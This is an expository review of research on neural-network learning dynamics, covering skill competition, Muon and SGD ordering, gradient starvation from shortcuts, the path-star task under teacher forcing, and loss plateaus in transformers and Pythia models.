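drᵢ/dt = −η pᵢrᵢ / (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + N₀)

Here η is a learning rate, and N₀ is the part of each update that helps no skill. The numerator is the size of a skill's own gradient, and the denominator is the total it competes with.

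Suppose one skill is ten times as frequent as another, so p₁/p₂ = 10, and there is no waste, so N₀ = 0. Dividing one skill's equation by the other's gives r₂ = r₁^(1/10). When the network has learned 90% of the frequent skill, r₁ = 0.1 and r₂ = 0.1^0.1 ≈ 0.79, so it has learned about 21% of the rare one. Adding the two equations shows that r₁ + r₂ falls at the constant rate η. If η = 1, the total takes 1.11 units of time to fall from 2 to its value at this point, 0.89. The network has learned 90% of the rare skill at time 1.9, when r₂ = 0.1 and r₁ is practically zero. That is about 1.7 times as long as it took to learn 90% of the frequent skill. It would take ten times as long if the network learned each skill at a rate proportional to its frequency.

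In the model, the rare skill would reach 90% at time 0.9 without the frequent skill. The frequent skill delays it by 1.0, exactly the time needed to learn the frequent skill in full. The delay stops growing once the frequent skill is learned, so this is competition rather than gradient starvation.

When one skill is ten times as frequent as the other, the rarer skill waits only partially. At a hundred to one, the network would have learned just 2% of the rare skill when it had learned 90% of the frequent one. In simulations with more skills, the domino effect was clear only when frequencies fell off steeply, and only for the first few skills. If the waste term N₀ is much larger than the other terms in the denominator, the denominator hardly changes, and each skill improves at a rate proportional to its own frequency, as in plain gradient descent. Liu and colleagues found that smaller batches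 and noisier gradients correspond to a larger N₀.

Sign descent makes a skill wait only if the skills also share weights. Liu and colleagues showed this with a loss made of four parts weighted 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Sign descent reduced all four parts at the same pace when each depended on its own weight, but one after another when each depended on a mixture of the weights.

The same thing happened in a real network that had to compute x² and y², where the y² task was rare. Over 100 runs, a standard network clearly learned one task after the other, but a network with a separate section for each task did not. Both networks had the same data, so this is good evidence that the two tasks were competing.

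### When the harder skill needs the easier one

The staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ shows how a network can build a harder skill out of an easier one.

Suppose a hidden unit starts with a weight of 0.01 on each bit. The bit x₁ predicts part of the target by itself, so its weight grows straight away. Neither x₂ nor x₃ predicts anything alone. Because the target contains the product x₁x₂, the signal that makes the weight on x₂ grow is roughly proportional to the weight on x₁, and it rises from about 0.01 to about 1 as that weight grows from 0.01 to 1. The signal for x₃ is roughly proportional to the product of the other two weights, so it rises from about 0.0001 to about 1 once both have grown. (These figures leave out constants that depend on the activation function.) If the target is just the parity x₁x₂x₃, no bit predicts anything alone, and the signal for each weight starts at about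 0.0001.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), measure this difference by a function's "leap", the largest number of new variables that a network has to combine in one step. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the three-bit parity a leap of 3. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ also has a leap of 3, so an easy first term doesn't help much if the next term adds many new variables. They conjecture that with d inputs, training time grows roughly as d² for a leap of 1 or 2, and as d raised to the power of the leap for larger leaps. With 100 inputs, this means about 10,000 steps for the staircase and 1,000,000 for the parity, again ignoring constants. They prove a version of this for some functions and two-layer networks.

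Liu and colleagues tested whether learning one skill depends on learning another. They trained a network on 32-bit inputs to learn three parities at once: that of bits 1 and 2, that of bits 3 and 4, and that of all four bits. The network began to learn the four-bit parity right after it had perfected the two-bit parities.

That could still have been competition, since a four-bit parity has a weaker gradient at first. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced it with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is just as complex but unrelated to the smaller parities. The network took much longer to learn this parity, so the smaller parities had helped it learn the original four-bit one, even if they also competed with that one for updates.

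The experiment doesn't show exactly how they helped. The network may have combined its two finished answers, or it may have benefited only from already having strong weights on the right four bits.

Dependence between skills can also outweigh frequency in determining which skill a model learns first. Liu and colleagues used their resource model to simulate a chain of three skills, where each skill needed the one before it. The model learned them in that order, even though the first skill was the rarest and the last was the most frequent.

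### Changing the order

If easy solutions often serve as steps towards harder ones, an optimiser that learns everything at once might miss something. Muon, an optimiser used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, provides a way to test this. The gradient for a matrix of weights consists of several directions with different strengths. Muon makes these strengths equal before it updates the weights, roughly as sign descent does for individual weights.

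*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version of Muon in the two-layer linear network. In this version, the weights a and b grow at the same constant rate for every pattern. If that rate is 1 and the weights start near zero, then a = b = t and u = t², so the network finishes learning a pattern at time √s. In the earlier example, it finishes the strong pattern at about 1.7 and the weak one at about 1.0. Muon reverses the order because the weights for both patterns grow at the same speed and the weak pattern has a smaller final value to reach.

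Dragutinović and colleagues then tested how this affects what networks learn. In one experiment, they added a bright pixel to each MNIST digit at a position that gave away the label. A network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on random batches, relied on the shape of the digit alone for much longer than one trained with Muon. But when they made the pixel brighter, Muon did better on digits without the pixel. SGD learns the strongest feature first, which helped when that feature was the digit's shape but hurt when it was the pixel.

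Two other experiments tested whether networks find a structure that several tasks share. In the first, a linear network had to learn the same simple mapping from each of seven input types to each of seven output types, but saw only 14 of the 49 possible pairings in training. When trained with SGD, it also gave correct answers on pairings it had never seen, whereas with simplified Muon it did badly on those despite learning the training pairings perfectly.

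In the second, a small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The network trained with SGD could then count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly.

Dragutinović and colleagues conclude that the usual order acts as an implicit curriculum, leading a network through simpler solutions that reveal the shared structure. A follow-up test partly supports this. Presenting the data to Muon in a planned order didn't help, but making it learn the weights in a planned order did. The tasks are small and were designed to have a hidden common structure, so they don't show how much large language models lose by training with Muon.

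Noise can restore the usual order. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, found that Muon learns patterns in parallel when it uses all the data for each update, but learns stronger patterns first when it uses small batches. An example with two gradients, 3 and 1, shows why. Without noise, both have the sign +1, so they produce equal steps. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10 often flips the sign, and the average sign becomes about 0.24 for the larger gradient and 0.08 for the smaller one, so the average steps are again about three to one. In the resource model, a larger waste term has a similar effect. For plain gradient descent, the noise averages to zero, which is consistent with Corlouer and colleagues' finding that noise doesn't change the order.

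In Jacobs and Burkholz's theory, the delays are weaker for a two-layer network than under plain gradient descent, and they get stronger with depth. Random batches don't always restore the benefits of the usual order. Dragutinović and colleagues also used batches in the seven-by-seven task, and simplified Muon still failed on the new pairings.

Evidence from larger models is limited. Jacobs and Burkholz trained an image transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and a language model with 162 million weights. In both, smaller batches led to weights with a lower effective rank, a measure of how many directions the weights use substantially. In the language model, making the batch four times as large raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they raised the learning rate to match. These figures describe the models at the end of training, so they don't show whether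 batch size changed the order in which the language model learned its skills.

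## How can an easy solution keep the intended one from being learned?

When two skills only compete for updates, the network can learn the harder one after it has learned the easier one. Gradient starvation can delay the target behaviour for much longer, because the network learns very little more from examples it already gets right by using a shortcut.

### Why the signal shrinks

In a yes/no task, let the margin m be the network's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. The network gives the right answer a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so the cross-entropy loss on that example is ln(1 + e^(−m)). The slope of this loss is

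d(loss)/dm = −1/(1 + e^m) = −(1 − p)

The example's weight in the gradient is therefore 1 − p, which falls quickly as the margin grows.

Suppose a shortcut is right on every example and supplies the whole margin m. If we choose units of time so that the margin grows at a rate equal to the weight, then dm/dt = 1/(1 + e^m). Integrating from m = 0 at t = 0 gives t = m + e^m − 1.

| Margin | Probability of the right answer | Weight of the example | Time to reach this margin |
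| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 8 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 152 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,035 |

The model has to learn the target behaviour from the same weighted examples. Suppose the behaviour begins to affect the answers only after it has built up 20 units of signal (weight multiplied by time). Without the shortcut, the weight stays at 0.5 and this takes 40 units of time. With the shortcut, the signal always equals the margin, because both grow at the same rate. The margin would therefore have to reach 20, which takes about e^20, or 485 million, units of time. No real training run would last long enough for the target behaviour to develop, even though the gradient never reaches zero.

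A shortcut that is right 90% of the time leaves far more signal, because the network stops at 90% confidence and the average weight stays at 0.18. Half of that weight comes from the 10% of examples where the shortcut is wrong. The target behaviour accumulates its 20 units in about 111 units of time, compared with about 1,010 for a shortcut that is right 99% of the time. Both shortcuts delay learning rather than prevent it, which fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that their network eventually learned a parity despite a 99% shortcut.

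Squared error has the same problem as cross-entropy. With labels of +1 and −1, the best output from the 90% shortcut is ±0.8, which reduces the signal towards the target from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, the same 36% as for cross-entropy. For a perfect shortcut, squared error is worse, because the error shrinks exponentially and the total signal towards the target over training is therefore finite.

### Experiments with perfect shortcuts

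Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They considered a class in which every example has one feature and a fraction λ of the examples also have a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either is enough to identify an example as belonging to this one. They proved, under strong assumptions, that the margin from the rarer feature is at most λ times the margin from the common one.

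Suppose a tenth of the examples have the rarer feature, and training stops when the network is 99% confident on examples with only the common one, which is a margin of 4.6. The rarer feature alone then gives at most a tenth of that margin, 0.46, or 61% confidence. Training to 99.99% confidence raises this limit only to 72%.

They also brightened the dogs and darkened the cats in a set of photographs, then trained a network to tell dogs from cats. It scored 100% on new photographs altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is no better than guessing.

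Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, showed that a small change in the data can have this effect. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on points from two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary between them. They then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now relied on the horizontal coordinate alone, which left the boundary very close to some of the points. Neither longer training, a different optimiser nor several standard remedies for overfitting restored the curved boundary.

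Their theory covers very wide networks trained with weight decay, a constant pull on the weights towards zero. In their definition, feature A starves feature B if making A stronger in the data makes the fully trained network respond less to B. They proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength that partly overlap in the examples. This is a stronger result than slow learning, because extra training doesn't help. With weight decay, training can settle where the weakened gradient only balances the pull towards zero.

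A perfect shortcut can be what keeps a network from learning the target behaviour only if the network could have learned that behaviour without the shortcut. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, checked this in their experiment with digits and photographs. GoogLeNet, one of the networks that had ignored the photographs, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Networks also ignored the harder features in artificial data, where a single threshold on one coordinate separated the classes and the other coordinates needed several. When Shah and colleagues scrambled the simple coordinate, the networks' performance fell to chance.

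*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeats the digit-and-photograph test with ten classes. The networks again relied mainly on the digits. There was also some evidence that, during training, the networks lost information about the photographs that their random starting weights had preserved.

All these experiments use shortcuts that researchers built into the data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that this is partly because features have no general definition and are easier to identify when researchers put them there. Building in the shortcut also means that no training example contradicts it. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network can predict every move in the book by finding the arrow, so learning chess would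 do little to reduce its loss further.

### Colour first, shape later

Real shortcuts usually have exceptions. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. They coloured 90% of the low digits red and 90% of the high digits green, so colour was a shortcut much like the one in the worked example. The networks learned colour quickly and relied mainly on shape only later. Colour was also the stronger pattern in the raw images, where it accounted for 25.4% of the variation in pixel values, compared with 16.6% for the difference between low and high digits.

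This order depended on the data and the training method. When Li and colleagues added strong random noise to the images, the network's bias towards colour grew, even though the noise contained no information about the digits. Their explanation is that the network can fit each conflict example by memorising its noise, so the training signal from these exceptions disappears too.

Smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour. Li and colleagues compared training on batches of 128 images with training on the whole set at once, and both networks fitted the training data perfectly. After small-batch training, the images' gradients, which show how each image would change the network's weights, separated the images mainly by digit, while after whole-set training they still separated them by colour. On new images with the usual colouring, the accuracies were close, at 98.06% and 97.10%. Small batches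 also mean more updates per pass through the data, which might by itself give the network more time to learn shape.

The network had learned both features in separate places. When the researchers froze one network and retrained only its last layer, with a penalty that favoured using few neurons, three of the 32 neurons were enough to identify the digit group and a different neuron was enough to identify colour. This supports their assumption that separate parts of the network handle shape and colour, though only for a small network and two obvious features. Their mathematical account also assumes squared error, so it isn't a direct test of the cross-entropy argument.

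Pezeshki and colleagues had earlier used coloured digits to test a remedy. Instead of weight decay, they added a penalty to the loss that grows with the square of the network's output:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2)m²

With λ = 0.01, every example has the same ideal margin of about 3.4. A network that relies on one strong feature tends to exceed that margin on some examples and fall short of it on others, so it can reduce the loss further by also using other features.

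In their version of the task, colour agreed with the training label about 85% of the time and shape 75%. At test time, colour disagreed with the label 90% of the time. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy and the penalty raised this to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. Both networks had still learned the colour shortcut, since both scored 9.4% when the researchers removed the digits and left only the colours. The penalty had made the network's predictions from colour less confident, which let shape outweigh colour.

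This is good evidence for the remedy but weaker evidence of starvation. Colour was the better predictor in that training set, so even the best classifier would have followed colour whenever the two disagreed. The researchers also used the test data to choose the penalty's strength.

The penalty also worked on photographs of celebrities. The network had to recognise blond hair, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data. A variant of the penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Reweighting the rare examples did slightly better, but required knowing the shortcut in advance.

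### The same loss of signal in next-token training

A language model gets a label for every token, while a classifier gets only one per example. The extra labels should provide far more information, but a model can sometimes predict most of the tokens without learning the intended skill.

The cause is teacher forcing. When a model trains on an answer of several tokens, it predicts each one while seeing the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have got them wrong itself. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a small puzzle, the path-star task, to show how this can keep a model from learning the intended solution.

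The puzzle is a graph shaped like a star, with several arms leading out from a central start node. The model sees a shuffled list of the connections, the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It has to write out the path from start to goal. Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 31 and the connections are

8→31, 7→3, 12→40, 25→8, 3→12, 7→25

The answer is 7, 25, 8, 31. The easy way to find it is to work backwards from 31: 31 comes after 8, 8 after 25, and 25 after 7. The model has to do all of this before it writes 25, because both 3 and 25 follow the start node and only the goal determines which is correct.

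The rest of the answer is much easier under teacher forcing. To predict the node after 25, the model is given 25 and can find the one connection that begins with it. It can predict 31 from 8 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unconscious cues. The cheat works for every node except the first one after the start.

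A model that has learned only the cheat can do no better on that first choice than guess among the d arms, which leaves a loss of ln d. In a graph with five arms, five nodes on each path (counting the start) and 100 possible node names, guessing names at random gives a loss of 4 × ln 100 ≈ 18.4 over the four nodes after the start. The cheat reduces this to ln 5 ≈ 1.61, removing 91% of the loss without using the goal.

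The cheat shrinks the gradient on the later tokens because it already predicts them. Their labels could otherwise have taught the model to trace the arm backwards one step at a time. The gradient on the first choice hasn't shrunk. The model gives the right node a probability of 0.2, so that token still has a weight of 0.8.

Without those intermediate steps, the first choice is all-or-nothing, like the indivisible circuit in the argument for the low-hanging fruit prior. With four steps and ten candidate lookup rules for each, the model has to search 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. If it could check each step separately, it would have to try at most 40 rules. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under assumptions like these, the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Learning a parity is hard in a similar way, and Hu and colleagues (2025) showed how to write a parity as a path-star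 puzzle in which the model has to predict only the first node.

### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer and Mamba, which uses a different architecture, from scratch, as well as GPT-2 Large, an older language model already trained on ordinary text. They trained each model on 200,000 puzzles until it fitted them perfectly, which meant memorising the first choices. They then tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of complete paths each model got right or, where it had to predict only the first node, the percentage of first nodes. All paths have five nodes.

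| Training | Model | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (guessing an arm) | | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Standard | Small transformer | 49.8 | 19.1 | 8.1 |
| Standard | GPT-2 Large | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| Standard | Mamba | 48.5 | 20.2 | 9.3 |
| First node only | GPT-2 Large | 50.2 | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Reversed answer | Small transformer | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Reversed answer | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
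| Reversed answer | Mamba | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| Teacherless | Small transformer | 99.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacherless | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| Teacherless | Mamba | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With standard training, every model guessed which arm led to the goal. To check that the models were using the cheat, the researchers gave them a random first node and let them continue. On these graphs, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. To rule out grokking, in which a model starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training set, the researchers trained the models that took less compute to train for up to 500 passes through the data.

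Reversing the answer almost solved the task. The models then start at the goal and need only one lookup to find each next node. This shows that they could represent the graph and follow its connections, at least when the answer came in a convenient order.

Teacherless training keeps the answer in its original order but hides the correct earlier nodes from the model. The model has to predict the whole path from the graph, so it can't use the cheat. GPT-2 Large learned the task this way for up to ten arms. It learned the nodes near the goal before the earlier ones, which suggests it was working backwards. But the method often made training too hard. The small transformer succeeded only on the simplest graph, Mamba never succeeded, and all three models failed on graphs with two arms and paths of 20 nodes.

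As the row for the first node alone shows, removing the other nodes from the answer didn't help. It should have helped if the cheat merely distracted the model or led it to a bad setting of the weights. GPT-2 Large succeeded only when it still had to predict the later nodes but couldn't use the cheat to do so. Those nodes therefore contained information that the model needed.

### Is the task unlearnable, or badly supervised?

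Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and then changed the task piece by piece. Small, standard transformer language models did not learn the original version in any of the 11 runs for each graph size. They succeeded in every run, with two to five arms, when he kept each arm's connections together and put the question before the graph. This version is easier than it looks because, as he later pointed out, a model can find the first node by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal.

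Architecture mattered too. In an ordinary language model, each token can use information only from earlier tokens. This makes randomly ordered connections harder to process, since a later connection may be needed to make sense of an earlier one. A model in which every token could use the whole sequence did much better. With enough layers and extra training examples that paired the same graph with different goals, it learned the fully shuffled task in at least 91% of runs for every number of arms up to five.

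Frydenlund also found that teacher forcing sometimes worked for a model that reads the graph in both directions and then writes the answer from left to right. On graphs with three arms, this model learned the task in five of 11 runs, so teacher forcing doesn't make the task impossible. But the ordinary language models still failed on shuffled connections, even though he proved that weights exist that would solve the task.

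A year later, Frydenlund found ways to train those models too. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), he argues that the original task suffers from "supervision adulteration", where extra information in the training examples interferes with what they were meant to teach. The correct earlier nodes, for instance, make most of the answer easy to predict and hide the smaller problems that would prepare the model for the first choice.

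His models trained on a constant supply of new graphs, so memorisation was no longer an obstacle. The standard task remained unlearnable even with nine nodes in total. Several changes made it learnable on small graphs:

- He hid some of the correct earlier nodes, or replaced them with random ones. A model that can't see the previous node has to trace back from the goal, and a node near the goal takes fewer steps than the first choice.
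- He trained the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the path above other nodes, with nearer nodes ranked higher. The model then has to identify more than the next node at every position.
- He named a random node on the arm as the goal, while still asking for the whole arm. When that node is close to the start, only a step or two of tracing is needed.
- He mixed graphs with arms of different lengths.

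The last two changes leave the Clever Hans cheat fully available, yet models still learned the task, which is strong evidence that the cheat isn't enough to cause the failure. The original task lacks easier versions of the backward search. Given goals one step from the first node, then two, then three, the model can build up the skill much as a network learns a staircase function. Training on tree-shaped graphs also helped models solve the star-shaped ones, because the branches contained smaller choices of the same kind.

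Frydenlund also questions whether planning is the difficult part. He trained models to begin by listing the first node of each arm next to the node at its end. They could find and sort both groups of nodes but usually couldn't match them up. The models learned the task in only four of 80 runs. Matching the nodes only requires following connections, not choosing between arms. In another test, the models could list the nodes of the correct arm in any order before answering. Listing them backwards would have made the task easy, but the models didn't discover that order.

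He concludes that the claim of a basic flaw in next-token prediction is unfounded or "at least extremely limited". The second seems fairer. His results show that an ordinary language model can learn the task with teacher forcing if the training data include easier steps, but they also confirm that it fails without those steps, even with unlimited new examples. None of his remedies worked reliably as the arms became longer or more numerous, and he doesn't know why the easier steps are necessary.

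The results are also sensitive to details. Hu and colleagues had found that naming random nodes as goals didn't help. When Frydenlund repeated his own version under the original conditions, with a fixed dataset and the question after the graph, only three of 20 runs succeeded.

### Predicting further ahead

If the missing signal is in the later tokens, a model should benefit from having to predict them early. In the simplest version, the model predicts at the start of the answer which nodes will appear anywhere in it. Frydenlund reports that Yin and colleagues (2024) found this solved the path-star task in most cases and did nearly as well as their more complicated method. Frydenlund's own ranking method did better than predicting an unordered set, presumably because it also uses the order of the nodes.

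*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar effect by editing the training text. Its method, Trelawney, copies a piece of later text to an earlier point, between two special markers. The model still predicts one token at a time, but it has to predict part of the ending before the middle. The method mixes edited and unedited examples so that the model can also write normally.

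For the path-star task, they copied nodes from later in the path to just before the first choice, leaving out the first node and the goal. Accuracy on graphs with two, five and 20 arms rose from 50%, 20% and 5% to 100%, even when the model answered without using the markers. The gain fits both accounts of the original failure, because the copied nodes restore a signal that the cheat had removed and also give the model shorter searches to practise. On two-arm graphs with longer paths of ten nodes, the model still guessed when it answered directly, but it reached 91% when it first wrote its own intermediate goal.

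There is less evidence from other tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers and found that it learned from fewer examples with teacherless training than with standard training. Writing the digits in reverse worked better still. The leading digits of a sum give some information about the later ones, but Bachmann and Nagarajan couldn't identify the exact cheat. They also conjecture that language models learn to write poor plot twists because, during training, the models can predict a story's resolution from the twist before it. They didn't test this, and Frydenlund doubts that the problem extends much beyond tasks where a model has to rebuild a graph from shuffled connections.

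Thankaraj and colleagues tested a harder graph problem, in which the model writes out the steps of an algorithm that finds groups of nodes that can all reach one another. With standard training, accuracy was 99% on graphs of size 5 but only 27% on graphs of size 15. Copying random pieces of the future into the training text raised accuracy on size 15 to 47.6%, with the model still writing its answer in the normal way, while accuracy on size 5 fell slightly to 97.8%. Standard training was already nearly perfect on small graphs, so it didn't fail completely on this task as it did on the path-star puzzle. The gain on large graphs suggests that including future text in training can help when next-token training works only partly, but it doesn't show that a shortcut had held the model back.

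## What is happening inside the model while the loss stands still?

A model whose loss has stopped falling may be stuck, or it may be developing internal structure that doesn't yet affect its answers. The loss curve looks much the same in both cases, so researchers have looked inside small models trained on tasks where they know the finished solution.

### A sliding sum

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on a task called the moving-window sum. The model reads 16 random numbers from 1 to 16, then writes 16 outputs:

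y₁ = x₁

yᵢ = (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) mod 17, for i = 2 to 16

The first output copies the first input. Each later output is the sum of the input at that position and the one before it, reduced to its remainder after division by 17. For the shorter input 5, 9, 14, 3, the first output is 5 and the second is 5 + 9 = 14. The third is 6, the remainder of 9 + 14 = 23, and the fourth is 0, the remainder of 14 + 3 = 17.

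Every training step used 256 new sequences, so the model couldn't memorise the answers. It quickly learned to copy the first token. Its loss then stayed almost level before dropping suddenly to the optimum. During the plateau, the model repeated tokens, so it might have answered 5, 8, 8, 8. When this repetition peaked, about 80% of its output tokens matched the next one, compared with about 6% in correct answers.

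The repetition reflects how similar the model's hidden states had become. A hidden state is the list of numbers the model computes for each output position, which its last layer turns into a token. Gopalani and Hu compared these states by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The average reached about 0.95 across all positions but the first, and states that are nearly parallel lead to the same token. The repetition and the nearly parallel states were both absent in the untrained model and appeared early in training.

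To compute yᵢ, the model has to attend to xᵢ₋₁ and xᵢ. The share of attention on these two inputs rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole run, much more gradually than the accuracy did. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but this share grew noticeably and the repetition declined.

The easy solution can't be holding the model back through gradient starvation here, because copying the first token removes only about 6% of the loss on the outputs and leaves the other 15 outputs with almost their full learning signal. In the path-star puzzle, the cheat removed 91% of the loss.

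Gopalani and Hu leave open why the attention is so slow to learn. One possible reason is that learning half of the right attention pattern barely lowers the loss. A model that attends only to xᵢ can rule out just one of the 17 possible answers, because xᵢ₋₁ is never zero. This lowers the loss on that output from 2.83 to 2.77, or by 2%. To remove the other 98%, the model has to attend to both inputs and know how to add them.

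### Changing the attention during training

The attention improved before the loss did, but that alone doesn't prove the improved attention ended the plateau. Gopalani and Hu tested this by changing the attention during training. In some runs they multiplied the attention on the right inputs by a constant. In others they gave the model already trained parts from an earlier, successful run and trained only the rest.

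| Change | Plateau | Similarity of hidden states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Long | Peaks at about 0.95 |
| Attention on the right inputs × 10 | Shorter | Peaks at about 0.6, briefly |
| Attention on the right inputs × 0.5 or × 0.2 | Much longer | Stays high for longer |
| Finished embeddings, plus the weights that direct attention | Almost none | Peaks at about 0.45 |
| Finished embeddings, plus all the attention weights | Almost none | Peaks at about 0.15 |
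| Finished MLP | Long | High |

(Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. The MLP here is the block that follows the attention.)

Multiplying the attention by ten also worked when the researchers started at step 25, 50 or 75. Finished embeddings without finished attention made little difference, so the attention weights were what mattered. The result for the MLP is a little harder to interpret, because a finished MLP depends on inputs in a particular form that a model with untrained attention can't yet provide.

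Other tasks showed a similar pattern, with different partial solutions. When the model added numbers of up to four digits, it first learned the final carry, which is always 0 or 1. When it had to rearrange a sequence, it first wrote the right tokens in the wrong order. Copying and reversing a sequence produced only very short plateaus. A task whose correct answer was one token repeated 16 times produced no plateau in the loss, so repetition itself seems to be an easy solution.

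*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) gives another reason why attention can be learned late. Its model detects whether a word contains a target letter. The model gives each letter a score, takes the average weighted by attention, and subtracts 1. The output should be +1 if the target letter is present and −1 if it is not. The ideal solution gives the target letter a score of 2 and all others 0, and puts all the attention on the target letter whenever it occurs.

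If every letter has the same score, moving attention between letters doesn't change the answer, so the attention gets no gradient. Suppose the model then learns the right scores for the letter A but still spreads its attention evenly. For the word CAB, it outputs 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. Moving attention to A would raise the output towards +1, so the attention now gets a gradient. Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that one update to the scores, then one to the attention, then further training of the scores is enough to learn the task. If the attention is updated first, the method always fails for at least one letter. Training only the scores or only the attention also fails.

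This probably explains only part of the delay in the moving-window sum, because the plateau persisted there even when the model had a finished MLP.

### From small models to Pythia and OLMo

Gopalani and Hu also looked for these signs in real language models. They gave 100 school science questions to early checkpoints of Pythia and had the models write eight tokens for each. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the average similarity of the hidden states was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were a single token repeated, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, another open model, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and 0.43 at step 600.

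Language models go through a similar phase very early in training. But Gopalani and Hu did not change the attention in these models, so this part of their work doesn't show that slow attention delays any particular ability.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, ten of each size, trained from different random starting points. The tasks included continuing a repeated sequence and completing the sentences about Mary and John. For each task, they found the first checkpoint at which a model gave the right next token. They recorded its attention patterns and imposed them on the previous checkpoint without changing that checkpoint's weights. Doing this for the 16 most helpful heads recovered most of the missing ability.

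The two checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment shows that attention was the last part missing, but not whether it had been the slowest part all along. Baherwani and colleagues also note that their models were small and the skills elementary.

The researchers varied the difficulty of artificial tasks. In one, each cell in a row changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours, and the model has to predict the next row. The relevant cells are always in the same relative places, but a longer row gives the model more places to look. Models learned the task smoothly with short rows and abruptly with longer ones. With 512 cells, they made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers steered attention towards the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row, so the delay evidently came from finding those cells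 rather than from learning the rule.

### Hidden progress on parity

Sparse parity has no partial solution such as copying or counting, and the network's accuracy stays near chance for most of the run. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that the network wanders at random until it finds the right bits. The most likely time for a random search to succeed is its first try, yet in a million runs no network succeeded near the start. Runs that began from the same weights also took similar times, even though they saw different examples.

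The gradient points slightly towards the bits that determine the target from the first step. In a small example, the input is five bits, each +1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two. The model is a single ReLU unit that starts with a weight of 1 on every bit, so it is initially active only when the bits add up to more than zero. Under the simplest loss that Barak and colleagues analyse, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of target × bit, counting inputs for which the unit is inactive as zero.

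For the first bit, target × bit is x₁x₂ × x₁ = x₂. Among the active cases, x₂ is more often +1 than −1, and the average is +3/16. For the third bit, the product is x₁x₂x₃, which averages −1/16. So the weights on the two parity bits grow, while the other three shrink. A single unit like this can't compute the parity, but its gradient shows which bits matter.

The difference shrinks as the number of bits grows. With n bits and k hidden positions, detecting it takes roughly nᵏ⁻¹ examples, ignoring constants, or about 2,500 for three hidden positions among 50 bits.

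Barak and colleagues also solved the equations for a simplified network, and the solution shows why steady progress can stay invisible. The network splits the bits into three groups, each containing one of the three hidden positions, then takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the three sums. If all weights start at 1, the weight w on the bit at each hidden position follows dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t), and the other weights don't change.

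Suppose each group has 100 bits. The right bit competes with 99 others whose sum is typically around 10 in size. The error falls below 49% only when w reaches about 3.4, at t ≈ 0.71, and it reaches zero by t = 0.99. The error therefore stays near chance for 72% of the training time, even though the right weights grow throughout. With 10,000 bits in each group, that share is about 97%.

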